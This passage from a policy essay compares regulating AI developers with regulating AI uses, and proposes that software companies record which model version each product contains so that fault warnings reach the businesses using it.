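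Supporters of rules for companies, such as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that a rule tied to one model's features can quickly go out of date. Rules for companies are also better than rules for uses at addressing risks that arise inside a developer before it releases anything, such as theft of the model or its careless use in the company's own research. But they offer little protection when a ten-person software company rents a safe model and lets it issue unlimited refunds.

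Rules for uses should probably be the main way to regulate most augmented software, because the companies that build and run a product choose its data, tools and permissions. But they depend on the model's maker for information they can't produce themselves, such as the model's known faults and the date of its next change. Article 25 requires written agreements on sharing such information, but only when the finished system is high-risk.

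Suppose a model's maker discovers that one version misreads American-style dates. It can warn the software companies that rent the model, but it may not know which products contain that version or who uses them. The software companies could pass on the warning if they kept a record of the model and version in each product, which would cost them very little. A hospital, bank or shop using an affected product would then know which of its own records to check.
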